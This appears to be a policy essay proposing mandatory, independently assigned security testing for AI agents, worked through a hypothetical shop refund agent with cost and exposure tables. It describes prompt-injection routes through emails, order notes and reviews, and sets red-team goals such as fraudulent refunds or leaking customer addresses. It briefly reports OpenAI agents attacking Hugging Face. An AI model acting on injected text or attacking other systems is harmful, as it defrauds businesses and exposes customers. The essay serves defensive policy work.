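Nuclear inspectors start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to the equipment an attacker would have to destroy. That approach suits agents well. The refund agent has a short list of tools, credentials and spending limits, so in an afternoon the shop can write down everything the agent is able to do, which no bank could do for its whole network. The ways an attacker could reach the agent are harder to list, because any email, order note or product review it reads could carry an attack.

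A shop that uses an AI agent should list every action the agent can take and every source of text it reads, and testers should be free to attack all of them. Target's assessor accepted a boundary that attackers later crossed, so if the shop wants to exclude its warehouse system, it should first let the testers try to reach that system through the agent.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging a developer of the most capable models by testing one component in isolation, because risk comes from the way software, hardware and management interact. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain business from the paper's proposal. But the test results for Claude Opus 4.6 support the warning, because they varied greatly with the surrounding software.

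Small firms will object to the cost of outside testing. An exemption based on revenue, like the one in Illinois, would be a mistake for agents, because a three-person company can give its agent access to thousands of bank accounts. Basing the exemption on the agent's permissions would be better. Companies of any size could skip outside testing for an agent that only drafts replies for staff to approve, but would need it for one that moves money, changes records or discloses personal data.

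Most small shops will also buy their agent from a vendor. If 500 shops use the same product with the same settings, they can split the cost of one $30,000 test and pay $60 each. A shop that connects an extra tool would itself have to pay to test that tool.

### Results that expire

The card industry's rule lets the company decide which changes are "significant" enough to need a new test. Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter approach, in which auditors would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and carry out extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents.

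Those conditions are easy to specify for an agent. The refund agent's test result would list the model version, the instructions, the tools, the spending limits and the sources of text. To avoid disputes over which changes are "significant", the rule would state what testing each kind of change requires. A small change to the instructions would require an automated rerun of earlier attacks. A new model, a new tool or a higher refund limit would require new attacks by skilled testers.

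The rule should also require model suppliers to announce their updates, because a shop can't retest after a change it doesn't know about. It should still require a test at least once a year, so that an agent that never changes doesn't go untested for years, as an infusion pump can.

### Testers the company does not choose

The Gujarat experiment with assigned auditors is the best evidence against letting companies pick and pay their own testers, as most security mandates do. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment and reached a similar view. It identifies five features that matter: how auditors choose targets, how independent they are, what access they get, what professional standards they follow, and what happens after the audit. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI companies to account.

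Recent AI laws and bills focus more on auditors' standards than on who picks the auditors. Illinois requires each developer to hire its own auditor. According to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), a June 2026 draft in Congress would have required large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The Washington Examiner reports that the FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. OpenAI has endorsed the act's plan for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

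CIO Dive reports that California enacted two laws on auditors in September. AB 1405 creates a state registry and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 sets up certified verification organisations that must be independent of the companies they assess, but the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. A newer California bill, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). These auditors might see much more than auditors who visit once a year, but they could also come to think of the staff as colleagues.

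Funding is a problem even for reputable testers. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR, the independent evaluator that investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Its findings were unflattering to OpenAI, so nothing suggests that the credits softened them. But an evaluator that depends on such gifts can investigate only companies willing to give them. METR also used a model from the same family as the agents that took part in the attack. Related models tend to share weaknesses, so a rule for agents should require testers to use at least one attacking model from a different developer.

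Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors, and the Assembly committee says Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding. Illinois can already charge large developers a share of the cost of running its law. A regulator of agents could charge a similar fee, scaled to what each agent is allowed to do, and use it to pay testers it assigns.

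There may not be enough testers to assign. Business groups told California lawmakers that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards and resources. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for the organisations it certifies. Both objections are fair, and if the pool had only three firms, assigning them at random would make almost no difference.

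The regulator could start with the agents that can do the most harm and use automated attackers for the repetitive work. To check applicants' competence as testers, it could give each one a copy of an agent with planted flaws and count how many they find. The experiment on card scanners showed that approved vendors can fail such a test, which no list of qualifications would have revealed.

### Goals from real attacks

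European bank tests take their goals from intelligence about real criminals. For the refund agent, the goals might be to get it to pay someone who bought nothing, reveal another customer's address, and send an email in the shop's name. The rule should set the goals and let the testers choose their methods, which they must be able to change after each failed attempt.

Banks had years of reported crimes to draw on, while attacks on agents are newer and companies have little reason to publicise them. The rule should therefore require companies to report successful attacks to the regulator, which would use them as goals for the next round of tests. The Carnegie report also calls for giving governments enough information about serious incidents.

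Testers should work on a copy of the shop's systems, using real orders with the names changed, and mix their attacks into ordinary customer emails to make the test harder for the model to detect.

The Business Software Alliance argues that a state scheme could lock in particular methods before the field has matured, and that governments should rely on international standards. A law that listed specific attacks would have this problem, but one that set only the goals, the deadlines and how independent the testers must be would go out of date more slowly. The regulator could put the technical detail in guidance, as the FDA does for medical devices. The alliance would prefer companies to assess their own risks. Those assessments help in deciding what an agent should be allowed to do, but they can't show whether an attack would succeed.

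Attack methods could also leak, and an email that fools one shop's agent may work on others built on the same model. The regulator needs to know what each attack achieved and how often it worked, but rarely its exact wording. Testers could give the wording only to the shop and the model's developer, who have to repair the weakness. The developer should then have a deadline, perhaps 90 days, to warn its other customers, because otherwise the secrecy would leave them exposed.

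### Containment before repair

A rule for agents should require a retest after repairs, as the card industry does, and set repair deadlines in days, as FedRAMP does. The tester, not the company, should rate the severity of the findings. The company should also have to name someone responsible for each repair, as European banks must.

Repairing the model may take a long time, and the shop can't do it. But within an hour, the shop can limit the agent to drafting refunds for staff to approve. Two deadlines therefore make sense: one day to contain an attack that reaches money or personal data, and 30 days to repair the weakness. The agent would be allowed to issue refunds again only after passing a retest with enough repetitions and variations to rule out luck. If the repair never works, staff would keep approving refunds by hand.

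The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, because no experiment has compared repair deadlines. A one-day limit on containment is stricter than FedRAMP's shortest deadline of four days, but removing a permission is much easier than patching a server.

### Public results and legal liability

Illinois's rule on publishing audits falls between the NRC's yearly count of lost exercises and the card industry's confidential reports. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, a developer must send it to the state and publish a redacted copy with a summary.

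For agents, the regulator should receive the full report and decide what the public summary contains. The summary could give the version tested, each goal with its number of attempts and successes, and the number of overdue repairs. Publishing it only after the repair deadline would make it less useful to criminals looking for weak shops.

The summary must also state what the test left out. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's method without addressing the legal problems with how it obtained its photographs. A shop could similarly advertise a clean test result for an agent it has since replaced.

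Companies may want legal protection from a certificate as well as good publicity. The original SB 813 would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. This would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for tests. But the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) objected that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and leaves victims to bear the loss. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. If a company changed its agent every month, a certificate from January could have protected it from claims over a flaw it introduced in June.

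By August 2026 the bill had a milder clause that let a court consider whether a company had undergone an audit to a recognised standard. The Business Software Alliance then raised the opposite worry, that companies without an audit would look negligent and voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice. A mandate removes that uncertainty for the companies it covers. The mandate should treat the test report as evidence rather than as a defence or proof of fault, and let courts ask whether the company fixed what the testers found. A certificate should not excuse a company like First American, which left open a flaw its own testers had found.

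### The refund agent under four schedules

Suppose the refund agent changes every month, and two of the twelve changes each year introduce a serious flaw. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to compare the options.

- A thorough human test costs $30,000 and has a 50% chance of catching each flaw.
- A short human test after a change costs $6,000 and has a 25% chance.
- Automated attacks cost $1,500 a month, including staff time to check the results. Each day they have a 10% chance of catching a flaw within their abilities, but 20% of flaws are beyond them.
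- Repair takes half a month.

By the exposure formula, a flaw stays open for 18.5 months on average with a yearly human test. Testing straight after each change avoids the initial wait, so the average is 3.5 months (1/0.25 − 1 + 0.5). Daily attacks expose 80% of flaws quickly, and those stay open for about 0.8 months, but the other 20% are left for the yearly human test. The overall average is then about 4.3 months (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 18.5).

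If each open flaw costs the shop a fixed amount per month in false refunds, the total yearly cost is the price of the tests plus two flaws × exposure × that monthly loss. The last three columns show this total for three different monthly losses.

| Schedule | Yearly price of tests | Average exposure (months) | Total if a flaw costs $200 a month | Total at $3,000 a month | Total at $30,000 a month |
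|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly human test | $30,000 | 18.5 | $37,400 | $141,000 | $1,140,000 |
| Short human test after each change | $72,000 | 3.5 | $73,400 | $93,000 | $282,000 |
| Daily attacks and a yearly human test | $48,000 | 4.3 | $49,700 | $74,100 | $309,000 |
| Daily attacks and a short human test after each change | $90,000 | 1.3 | $90,500 | $97,700 | $167,000 |

The yearly test is the cheapest of the four options when an open flaw costs less than about $640 a month. Between $640 and about $7,000, daily attacks with a yearly human test are cheapest. Above that, the cheapest option is to have people test every change as well.

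The ranking depends heavily on how many flaws the automated attacker can't find and how quickly it finds the rest. If it couldn't find fewer than about 15% of flaws, daily attacks with a yearly human test would leave flaws open for less time than short human tests after each change, and would still be cheaper. If each day it caught only 1% of the flaws it can find, flaws would stay open for an average of 6.4 months under the daily schedule, up from 4.3. Short human tests would then be cheaper than daily attacks once a flaw cost about $4,200 a month, instead of about $14,000.

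The quality of the short tests matters just as much. If they caught 10% of flaws instead of 25%, testing after each change would leave flaws open for 9.5 months on average. A rule that required a test after every change but allowed careless tests could therefore be less effective than daily automated testing and cost more.

Repair time doesn't affect the ranking of the schedules, because it adds the same amount of exposure to each. But if repair took three months instead of two weeks, each schedule would have 2.5 more months of exposure. That increase is almost twice the total exposure under the most thorough schedule with two-week repairs.

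The final column exaggerates the danger of yearly testing, since a shop losing $30,000 a month would probably notice the loss in its accounts. It would be less likely to notice a flaw that leaked customers' addresses. Such a leak would harm the customers, so a shop that considered only its own losses would test too little.

These results are a reason not to set a single testing interval for every agent. Small firms can also reduce their testing burden cheaply by limiting what an agent can do without approval. If the shop caps the agent's unapproved refunds at $500 a month in total, and software outside the model enforces the cap, no flaw in the agent's judgement can cost the shop more than that in refunds. A yearly test would then be enough for refunds, though the shop would still need to protect customers' data.

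### Records that would show whether the rule works

The detection rates in the example are guesses, but a regulator could measure them by planting known flaws and counting how many each tester finds. Twenty flaws would give only a rough estimate, because a tester who found six could have a true detection rate between about 12% and 54%. Pooling the results of many tests would narrow the range. The regulator would have to vary the planted flaws, or testers would learn to look for those and little else.

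The rule could also require two testers to examine the same agent independently. If one finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they found 14, so about six remain. If the testers tend to miss the same flaws, the true number is higher.

The regulator should apply the rule to companies in stages, in random order, so that it can measure the effect on security. Far more companies use agents than run nuclear plants or systemically important banks, so there should be enough for a fair comparison. Successful attacks on agents may also be more common than serious breaches. If 40% of companies suffered a successful attack each year and testing halved that share, a comparison with about 80 companies in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

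Companies' own incident reports would be a poor measure, because companies that test more will notice more attacks. The regulator should instead have the same team attack a random sample of agents from both groups, with permission but without warning anyone of the date, and compare how often the attacks succeed. The sample should include agents from companies still waiting for their first compulsory test.

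Each finding needs a permanent number, a cause, and the dates of discovery, containment, repair and retest. The repair failed if the next tester succeeds with the same attack, and if a different attack succeeds for the same reason, the company blocked one attack without fixing the underlying cause. The record should also show how many attempts each successful attack took, so that the regulator can tell whether attacks are getting harder, something the Bank of England's summaries don't show.
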